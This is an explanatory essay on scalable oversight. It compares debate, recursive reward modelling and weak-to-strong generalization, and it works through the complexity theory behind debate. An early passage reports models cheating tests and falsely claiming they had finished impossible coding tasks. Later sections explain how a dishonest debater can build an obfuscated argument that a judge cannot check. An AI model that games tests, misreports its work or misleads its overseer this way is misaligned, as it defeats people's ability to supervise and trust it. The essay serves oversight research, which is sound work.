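# What "hard" means in arguments for scalable oversight: debate, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalization

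## Scalable oversight and the senses in which a task can be hard

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge without help. The problem arises because, for much useful work, such as answering emails or writing software, nobody can write a formula that scores good behaviour. Developers instead collect judgements of a system's outputs and train the system to produce outputs that are rated higher. The *overseer* is the person, or the weaker AI model, whose judgement supplies that training signal.

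*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic method, called reward modelling. A user gives feedback on what an AI agent has done. A second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback to predict what the user wants, and the agent learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. The user has to be able to recognise a good outcome, but doesn't need to know how to do the task or which of the agent's actions led to success. The method can therefore produce agents that outperform their users, as long as the users can still recognise good outcomes.

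If the overseer cannot tell a good result from a bad one, training still continues and rewards whatever the overseer approves of, including mistakes that look right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this selects for the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They cite 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished. The developers could see these failures because they knew in advance that the tasks were impossible, but the overseer has no such knowledge on most hard tasks.

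Training for correct answers can also make answers harder to judge. Jan Leike described an OpenAI experiment that showed this in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correctness, and asked people to judge whether its solutions were right. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit people to 45 seconds to make the judging difficult. People's accuracy fell as training went on.

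Three proposals try to keep the training signal useful in different ways. The first is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI agents argue against each other in short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which would let the judge reach sound verdicts on questions far beyond their own ability.

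*Recursive reward modelling*, from Leike and colleagues, repeats reward modelling in stages. Agents that the user has already trained help the user evaluate the next agent, which works on a more complex task. The method rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* leaves the overseer's judgement as it is. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, including the wrong ones, and measure how far the strong model outperforms the weaker one. If the strong model already has the ability to do a task, imperfect labels may be enough to bring it out.

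All three proposals concern "hard" or "complex" tasks, but their proponents mean different things by those words. Irving and colleagues take their scale of difficulty from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. For Leike and colleagues, "easier" can mean requiring less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notion in complexity theory. In his later talk, Leike was concerned with somewhat ambiguous questions to which nobody has the true answers, such as whether an agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Evidence that a method copes with one of these difficulties may be only weak evidence that it copes with the others.

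### Five senses of "hard"

*Computational difficulty* is how the number of steps needed to solve a task grows with the task's size. It depends only on the task. A given algorithm needs the same number of steps to factor a thousand-digit number regardless of how much the person watching knows.

The *verification gap* is how much less work it takes to check a result than to produce it. A wide gap helps the overseer, so a task is hard here when the gap is narrow. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of optimisation problems whose solutions come with a certificate, which is extra data that proves the solution optimal. Finding the solution may take a powerful computer, but a phone could verify it.

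In practice the verification gap depends on the resources the overseer has for checking, although on paper it too belongs to the task alone. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key or a set of tests can turn a slow check into a quick one. In an extreme case from November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof, Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, came with 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person could read through that much code, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove. Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may code a theorem into Lean incorrectly and so verify a different one.

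Whether a task seems verifiable also depends on the quality of the attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years of development. The earliest models got so little right that no test of their work could have distinguished better attempts from worse ones. Someone evaluating the task at that time could have concluded that it was unverifiable, when the problem was that the models were too weak.

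*Horizon length* is how long a task takes, or how long one must wait before anyone can see its result. The waiting time depends only on the task. The working time also depends somewhat on the worker, but neither depends on the overseer. A forecast of next year's harvest is easy to check once the harvest is in, but no amount of computing power or expertise in agronomy lets an overseer check it sooner.

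An *expertise gap* exists when the task needs knowledge or skill that the AI has and the overseer lacks. The gap depends on the overseer and the AI as well as the task, so changing the overseer can remove it. Researchers use this in what Leike calls sandwiching evaluations, where they pay someone more expert than the experiment's ordinary judges to supply better labels and then measure the judges against those labels. The method stops working when no human is expert enough to supply them.

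*Flawed judgement* means that overseers make systematic errors about what a good answer is, even with time and information. A majority vote among ten reviewers removes most of their unrelated mistakes, but not a bias they all share. Flawed judgement also depends on both the task and its overseers, but replacing an overseer with a better-informed one may not help, because experts may share the error.

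The common phrase "hard to verify" conflates several of these senses. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which says that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI on it. He divides verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem. A task can lack any one of these and have the rest. When the obstacle is the cost of checking, money and faster machines will gradually overcome it, and AI systems will probably learn such tasks fairly soon, but when people do not agree on what a good solution is, a larger budget does not obviously help.

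The related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks applies across all five senses. Bowkis and colleagues, adapting Leike's definitions, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria, so that success can be verified and experts reliably agree, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. *Benchmarking Real Work* says a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been achieved. It also treats fuzziness as distinct from length, and says existing tests of long tasks contain too little fuzziness.

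A fuzzy task can be easy to supervise. Almost everybody can tell whether a picture shows a bus, though nobody can state exactly what makes it a picture of one. Only some fuzzy tasks also involve flawed judgement, and these are the ones Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. A crisp task can still require more computation than any machine will ever perform.

### The complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort precisely defined problems into classes by how much time or memory they take to solve. The smallest class needed here is *P*, for polynomial time. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in at most n^c steps, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* (2018) gives the example of deciding whether a number is prime. Theorists treat the problems in P as easy for a computer.

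*NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of deciding whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method of finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for all.

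Everything in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal remains open, though most researchers expect that they differ, and Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), puts his confidence in this at 96%. Even a proof would not establish how hard a problem of ordinary size is, because a complexity class describes how effort grows as inputs grow without limit. Fortnow notes that P and NP could differ while existing software handles the cases people care about well. The Exponential Time Hypothesis illustrates the same gap between theory and practice. It held that one central NP problem, deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, takes exponentially growing time. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every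 input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that any computer could store.

The *polynomial hierarchy* extends NP by adding replies. Irving and colleagues write H for a polynomial-time checker that stands in for the human judge, and q for the question:

- H(q): the checker answers alone. This gives P.
- ∃x H(q, x): there is a witness x that satisfies the checker. This gives NP.
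- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): there is an x that satisfies the checker whatever reply y anyone makes. This is the second level of the hierarchy.

One example is the question of whether some smaller electronic circuit behaves exactly like a given one. A proposed circuit x does not by itself prove that the answer is yes, because x must agree with the original on every possible input y, although checking any single input is quick. Each further alternation of "there is" and "for every" moves the question up a level, and the hierarchy consists of all the levels with a fixed number of alternations.

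If the number of alternations may grow with the size of the question, the result is *PSPACE*, which contains the polynomial hierarchy. Equivalently, PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For example, to find out whether there are more than k primes below 2^n, a computer can test the numbers one by one and keep a running total. The total fits in about n binary digits, but the loop passes through 2^n numbers. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, from 1987, is faster but still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Their best-known theorem is that debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge.

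An *oracle* is an imaginary black box that answers questions of one kind in a single step. An algorithm with an oracle for the Facebook question could ask about any network and get the right answer, without any explanation of how the box found it. Theorists use oracles to study what would follow if an algorithm had a certain ability. The results can depend greatly on the choice of oracle. Gasarch recalls that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others.

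Complexity classes apply only to precisely defined problems. "Should we interview Eve?", one of Irving and colleagues' examples of a debate question, is not precisely defined. No formal condition determines the right answer, so the question is neither in P nor outside it. Later work on debate therefore models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a yes-or-no verdict on any small question. This makes it possible to prove theorems about debate, but these theorems take the verdicts as given, so they cannot show that a real person's verdicts deserve the same trust.

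### Five tasks compared

The table applies the five senses of "hard" to five tasks. The overseer is an educated person with an ordinary computer and no special training. The round trip must visit every point of a network exactly once and return to its start. Machine code is the sequence of numeric instructions that a processor runs. In the last task, which comes from Bowkis and colleagues, the overseer must decide how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a newer model is secretly pursuing goals of its own.

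| Task | Computational difficulty | Verification gap | Horizon length | Expertise gap | Flawed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the primes below a very large number | High | Narrow: a bare total offers nothing to test | Computing time only | None | No |
| Finding a round trip through a large graph | High | Wide: trace the route | Computing time only | None | No |
| Releasing a new gene into an ecosystem | Not defined | Narrow: the release is the test | Years or decades | Wide | Possible |
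| Reviewing machine code for faults | Modest for a short program | Wide for a reported fault, narrow for "no faults" | Short | Wide; small for a specialist | Rarely |
| Judging how far one safety experiment bears on another model | Not defined | Narrow | Open-ended | Wide; specialists also disagree | Yes |

Counting primes and finding a round trip through the points of a graph are both precisely defined tasks that ordinary computers cannot do at large sizes, but they differ greatly in how easily an overseer can check the answer. An overseer can check a proposed route by tracing it and ticking off the points, but cannot tell by looking whether a count of primes is off by one. If the AI reports that the graph has no round trip, the overseer loses this advantage because there is no route to trace. Cook observes that certifying that a problem has no solution is generally harder than exhibiting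 one, because it is difficult to know when one has looked hard enough.

Reviewing machine code is lopsided in the same way. If a reviewer points to a faulty instruction, a specialist can check that instruction, but if the reviewer reports no faults, the specialist has to read the whole program to confirm it. A layperson can't do either. Hiring a specialist removes most of the difficulty here, but it wouldn't help someone counting primes.

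In the gene example, a biologist's advice narrows the expertise gap but doesn't shorten the wait to see the effects. Releasing the gene might take an afternoon, but its effects on other species would emerge over many generations, and by then nobody may be able to reverse them.

Judging the safety experiment takes little computation, and the overseer can read the whole write-up in an hour. But specialists who read it may still disagree about the experiment's relevance. They cannot settle the disagreement by putting the newer model in a position to do serious harm and watching what happens, because they would discover a mistaken judgement through the harm it caused.

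## Debate and the claim that hard means hard to compute

Counting primes is one of the tasks Irving and colleagues use to argue for debate. An overseer given only the final count has nothing to test. But they show how a judge who can only add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime could settle a count that no computer will ever finish, if two much stronger agents argue about it first.

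### The game

The game has two agents, Alice and Bob, and a judge.

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The debates are for training, and afterwards an agent can stop at step 2 and answer without debating.

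The argument for debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, an agent that lies will lose to a good opponent, and training on wins and losses should push both agents towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can, without anyone having to detect honesty.

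"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with every statement, so the debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge already feels sure.

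This exchange never covers beaches or the cost of flights. The full case for Bali is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. If the players are strong, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because Alice would have raised a better objection than the passport if she had one. The rules also penalize changing course, so Alice should lose if she abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii. An agent that refutes one of its opponent's claims does not have to answer the others. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good but can count the score at the end of a game between two experts.

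### From direct answers to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as H, the polynomial-time checker, to work out how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. In this model, each extra statement takes the game one level up the polynomial hierarchy.

| Statements | Formula | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Imitating answers that people supply |
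| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Learning from people's verdicts on the agent's own answers |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Second level | A game of one move each |
| n, fixed | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | nth level | A game of n moves |
| Polynomial in the length of q | The same, with the number of moves growing | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

Each "there is" in a formula is a move by Alice, who wants H to return 1, and each "for every" is a move by Bob, who wants it to return 0. In the example of the smaller circuit, Alice proposes a circuit x, Bob names an input y on which he says x differs from the original, and the judge runs both circuits on y. If a suitable circuit exists, Alice can win by proposing it, because it matches the original on every input. If none exists, Bob can win by naming an input on which Alice's circuit differs from the original. Under perfect play, Alice therefore wins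 if the formula is true, and Bob wins if it is false.

The theorem extends this to longer games. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge H for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves the problem. The two-line proof uses a textbook result that any question in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula ending in a polynomial-time H. A debate judged by H plays out that formula move by move. The proof of the textbook result repeatedly halves a long computation until only a single step is left to check.

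Most of the mathematics is much older than the proposal. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, find the idea of debaters with unlimited computing power before a polynomial-time judge in 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues. Irving and colleagues added the suggestion that a person could replace this judge and that developers could train AI systems on the person's verdicts.

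### Counting the primes up to 16

There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge asks her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. The two parts must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that part in the same way.

| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
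|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

After four choices by Bob, Alice has committed herself to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards Bob the win. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but Bob would have chosen the part that contained it. If she had said six and split the total truthfully each time, her final claim would have been true whatever Bob chose.

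Doubling the range adds only one round. For all numbers of up to a thousand digits, the debate takes about 3,322 rounds, and the judge checks one addition in each. But both debaters need to know how many primes lie in enormous ranges, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10^500 steps.

Debate has this power because Alice can commit to subtotals. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler game in which the debaters can only reveal individual facts, and the judge will hear at most N facts from each. If the answer depends on no more than N facts, either debater can reveal them all, and the judge reaches the right answer. If it depends on even one more, the debate can fail completely. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether an odd number of the facts are true, and each fact is as likely to be true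 as false. Until every fact is revealed, the judge has no reason to favour either answer.

The question of whether there is an odd number of primes up to 16 has the same form, with sixteen facts to reveal. Debaters who can state subtotals settle it in four rounds. Kovařík and Carey therefore think it is critical to debate's success that debaters can make high-level claims that an opponent can later show to be false.

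### What the theorem assumes

The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob needs it to know that the subtotal for 9–16 is the false one. If he could only guess, and Alice kept her lie in one half each time, he would have a 1 in 16 chance of reaching the false claim about 15. In the thousand-digit version, his chance would be about 1 in 10^1000. An honest Alice would need the same power to state the correct subtotals.

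*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this assumption too strong, and no real system will satisfy it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any AI, however capable, will solve the worst cases of even the hardest problems in NP, which are far easier than the hardest problems in PSPACE. When both debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into steps so that neither debater can find the faulty step.

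The theorem also assumes that both debaters play optimally. It shows that a winning strategy exists, but not that training will find it. Irving and colleagues are encouraged by systems that learned Go and chess by playing against themselves, but they know of no theory that explains why such training should converge to optimal play. In one possible failure they describe, both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

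Lechner and colleagues found a more basic difficulty. In most theoretical work the debaters already know how the judge will rule, but in training they have to learn this from one verdict at a time. In some of the problems the researchers constructed, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Debate works in the theorem because the debaters oppose each other, so this result is a reason to doubt that the theorem describes what training would produce.

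Finally, the judge must correctly answer the small question at the end of the debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they model judges as "limited but free of error".

In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude only that, in principle, people's inability to judge hard answers directly need not limit what an AI can learn from human feedback. The limits would then come from the models and the training.

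### How many bits the judge has to read

Polynomial time can still be far more time than a person has. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the judge's work by a problem's *debate query complexity*, which is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly.

They describe the computation as a circuit of s gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one according to a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They prove that the judge never needs more than log₂(s) + 3 bits. Suppose Alice says that the circuit's final output is 0 and Bob says that it is 1:

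1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output, as Alice wrote it, does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then reads Alice's values for that gate and its inputs, which takes three more.
4. The judge compares the three values with the gate's rule. If they break the rule, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

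If every gate followed its rule, the final output would be correct, so a false final output means that Alice broke a rule somewhere, and Bob can point to the place. (If she writes 1 as the final output, she contradicts her own answer, and Bob can point to that instead.) For a circuit of a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. Alice writes a million bits, but only Bob has to read them all.

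The same trick works on the judge's own reasoning. If the judge follows a known procedure, Alice can write out every step and Bob can challenge one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that the judge cannot do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits.

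The paper's conclusion is that judging a million-bit question takes around 20 bits, whatever the problem, but 20 bits is the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's procedure. For a procedure with n² gates it is 43 bits, which is still very few.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) gives an even smaller number. It proves that a judge who makes some choices at random can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The two results are compatible because the 1995 bound covers only what the judge reads of the debate, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues also count what the judge reads of the question.

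These bounds account very well for the judge's work, but they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They also assume that both debaters know the circuit, and nobody knows the circuit for a person's judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the debaters cannot see how the judge works, and how many bits the judge needs when a question depends on human values.

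### The judge's competence

The number of moves, the memory and the number of gates in these theorems describe the computation, not the judge. "Hard" here means hard to compute, and the AI's advantage over the judge is that it can compute more. Lechner and colleagues observe that researchers working on scalable oversight have largely made the same assumption.

The phrase "one can choose a polynomial-time judge" assumes that a competent judge is available. For counting primes, the theorist chooses a judge who tests primes correctly. Developers who use people as judges have to rely on the judgement those people already have. With a different judge, the debate still has an optimal outcome, but that outcome shows what Alice can get that judge to accept, whatever Bob replies, rather than the answer to the original question.

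Suppose the judge in the example believes that 15 is prime. Alice's claim of seven now survives, because Bob's best line of attack ends at 15 and the judge rules for Alice. If she had truthfully said six, Bob could have led the debate to 15 and won. Perfect play therefore produces the wrong total, even if the judge is right about every other number. Someone spot-checking random numbers in a large range would probably miss the one mistaken belief, but optimal debaters would go straight to it.

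Lechner and colleagues prove a related result about learning. For any constant d greater than 1, they construct problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run.

Irving and colleagues hope that debaters can reduce a dispute to a final question that almost anyone would answer correctly. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice has to say where the first mistake is, which stops her from moving on to a new objection whenever one fails. The debate narrows to the inference that if free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, and both forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, then the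 free functor is unique too. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and ask whether an agent could slip in a step that only looks logical.

The announcement of the debate proposal concedes that people might be poor judges, even of the simplest disputed facts, or might believe whatever they want to believe. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. A biased judge who changes their mind when someone points out the bias could reach unbiased verdicts, while a judge who welcomes statements that appeal to the bias could end up more biased than before. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it, though the paper offers this only as an intuition.

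The PSPACE theorem does not establish whether people are above that threshold. The one experiment Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 could not establish this either, because its judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture, and the debaters' advantage was that they could see the rest.

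## What debate can settle when the debaters' computing power is limited

The PSPACE theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Later researchers asked what debate can settle if the honest debater has only about as much computing power as the dishonest one. Because of their answers, how "hard" a question is in work on debate now depends less on the length of the computation than on whether an honest debater can expose a false argument without knowing exactly where it goes wrong.

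### Experiments with human debaters

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI looked for ways to get correct answers from experts when the people evaluating the answers were not experts. The work took place in the second half of 2019, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) continues the account. In each debate, one person argued for the right answer to a physics question, another argued for a wrong answer, and a third judged. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges were careful but could not settle the debates from their own knowledge.

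The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters were evasive, so the new rules required each side to state definite claims, and the debate continued on one of them. Others used ambiguous words and chose the convenient meaning later. The researchers added *cross-examination* to prevent this. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know what has happened in the debate since, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. The experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement answered instead.

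None of the rule changes dealt with obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the faulty step. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. But they gave no win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. So the experiments show that people can construct these arguments, but not how often the arguments would succeed.

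### An error that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano show how the trick works with an example from logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement X that neither debater knows to be true or false, and makes two claims:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, which Bob knows is false. In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of Alice's claims is therefore false, the first if X is false and the second if X is true. Bob knows that one of them is false, but he can't say which.

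Alice can now support each claim with two more, using new unknown statements Y and Z. She supports claim 1 with "if Y, then X" (1a) and "if 1a, then X" (1b). She supports claim 2 with "if Z, then claim 2" (2a) and "if 2a, then claim 2" (2b). Again, exactly one of the four new claims is false.

| X | Y | Z | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1a |
| False | False | Either | 1b |
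| True | Either | True | 2a |
| True | Either | False | 2b |

If each unknown statement is as likely to be true as false, each of the four claims has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 claims. A judge who checks one at random will find it true 1,023 times out of 1,024.

A judge would probably distrust claims as odd as these. In the physics debates, though, the dishonest debaters could make each step sound natural. They looked for a sub-claim that an honest expert might make, and chose one that was probably true if their answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer was wrong. Then they argued that the sub-claim supported their answer. After enough repetitions, a debater either is defending something true or has many plausible false assumptions to use.

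The judge can't reject every long argument in which each step matters, because honest arguments often have this form too. In the honest examples that Barnes and Christiano published, the debaters had already made 20 to 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. To rule for the honest side on the smallest claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect.

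In number theory, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that one of these non-prime numbers is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can run the test and know that she is lying, but to say which range contains a factor, he would have to narrow down the factors themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that the security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to find them efficiently.

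Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. A physics expert may have no such explanation, and may only be able to say that they have solved many similar problems and that this approach feels wrong.

### Short for the AI, long for the judge

The physics experts reached their answers using concepts and intuitions that shortened the problem, rather than through hundreds of small steps. A layperson who lacks those concepts needs each of them justified, and the full justification may be far longer than the experts' reasoning.

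Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which it can take reliably. If a person needs 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one, the version the person could judge has a million steps. If each of those smaller steps also relies on concepts that take 1,000 steps to explain, that version has a billion steps. The AI may be able to do the original computation easily but be unable to write out the billion-step version or search it for an error.

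Researchers originally hoped that debaters would not need to write it out, because they could go straight to the part in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from software. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a single call to a library (a package of ready-made code). Alice quotes the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number and can ignore the rest of the code.

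This works because Bob knows where the fault is. If the program is so tangled that neither debater can locate the fault, Bob has no reason to choose one function over another. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only with arguments that are small enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many errors.

In terms of complexity classes, this is much weaker than the earlier results. The 2018 theorem covered PSPACE, and cross-examination had extended it to an even larger class. With polynomial-time debaters, Barnes and Christiano expect debate to reach only *MA*, which resembles NP except that the checker may make random choices and has a small chance of error. Someone must still be able to write down a proof of polynomial length.

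### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that restriction and ask how little a person then has to judge. They model human judgement as an oracle. In the simplest version of their protocol:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts the verdict.
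2. Bob reads everything and points to a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

This extends the debate about a circuit of gates, in which Bob named one faulty gate, to computations in which some steps are questions for a person. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, whichever side they are on. The number of human verdicts stays fixed as T grows. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power, so the theorem establishes that, for these tasks, a lie is harder to tell than to refute, which was only a hope in the original proposal. Obfuscation does not help Alice, because every step is written out in a form that a person could judge, and Bob has time to check them all.

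People don't always give the same verdict on the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random, with some probability of "yes" for each question. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes one and estimates that a person would see a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

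The random version works only if small errors in the estimates do not add up to a large error in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every estimate is within one percentage point of the truth, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. The number of human ratings grows with K², so on a task of a million steps the method saves effort only if K is well below 1,000. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires millions of ratings to settle one objection.

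The main burden, though, falls on the debaters. In the software example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation, and they list as an open problem the case where an AI's computation has no written version short enough to produce. Their theorem doesn't help an AI that can follow the 1,000-step reasoning but can't write out the billion-step version.

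### Estimating the chance of an error

Prover-estimator debate again splits claims into sub-claims, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, breaks the problem down, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
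2. Alice divides the claim into sub-claims. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false among them.
3. Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the original claim. Alice earns a reward if this differs from his earlier estimate and she has correctly said whether that estimate was too high or too low.
4. Alice chooses the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the debate continues there.
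5. At the last level, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's next estimate.

In the example of the large number, suppose Alice claims that each of two ranges contains a factor, when only one of them does. Bob can say that each claim has a 50% chance of being true and that there is no chance of both being true, which is exactly what he knows. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't tell which of his estimates is too high, so she can't reliably earn a reward. If she did know, she could exploit his ignorance, which is why the theorem compares Bob's computing power with hers.

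The main theorem has two parts. *Completeness* means that if Alice is honest, can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a stable way of splitting the problem, she earns at least a certain average reward whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. For example, if she answers a tenth of the questions falsely, she loses about a tenth of the reward that honesty would have brought her.

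*Stability* means that small errors in the sub-claims have only a small effect on the main claim. A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ is better. Without stability, Bob could give a badly wrong estimate for a true claim and justify it by being slightly wrong about each of many sub-claims, and Alice would earn too little for catching any one of these errors.

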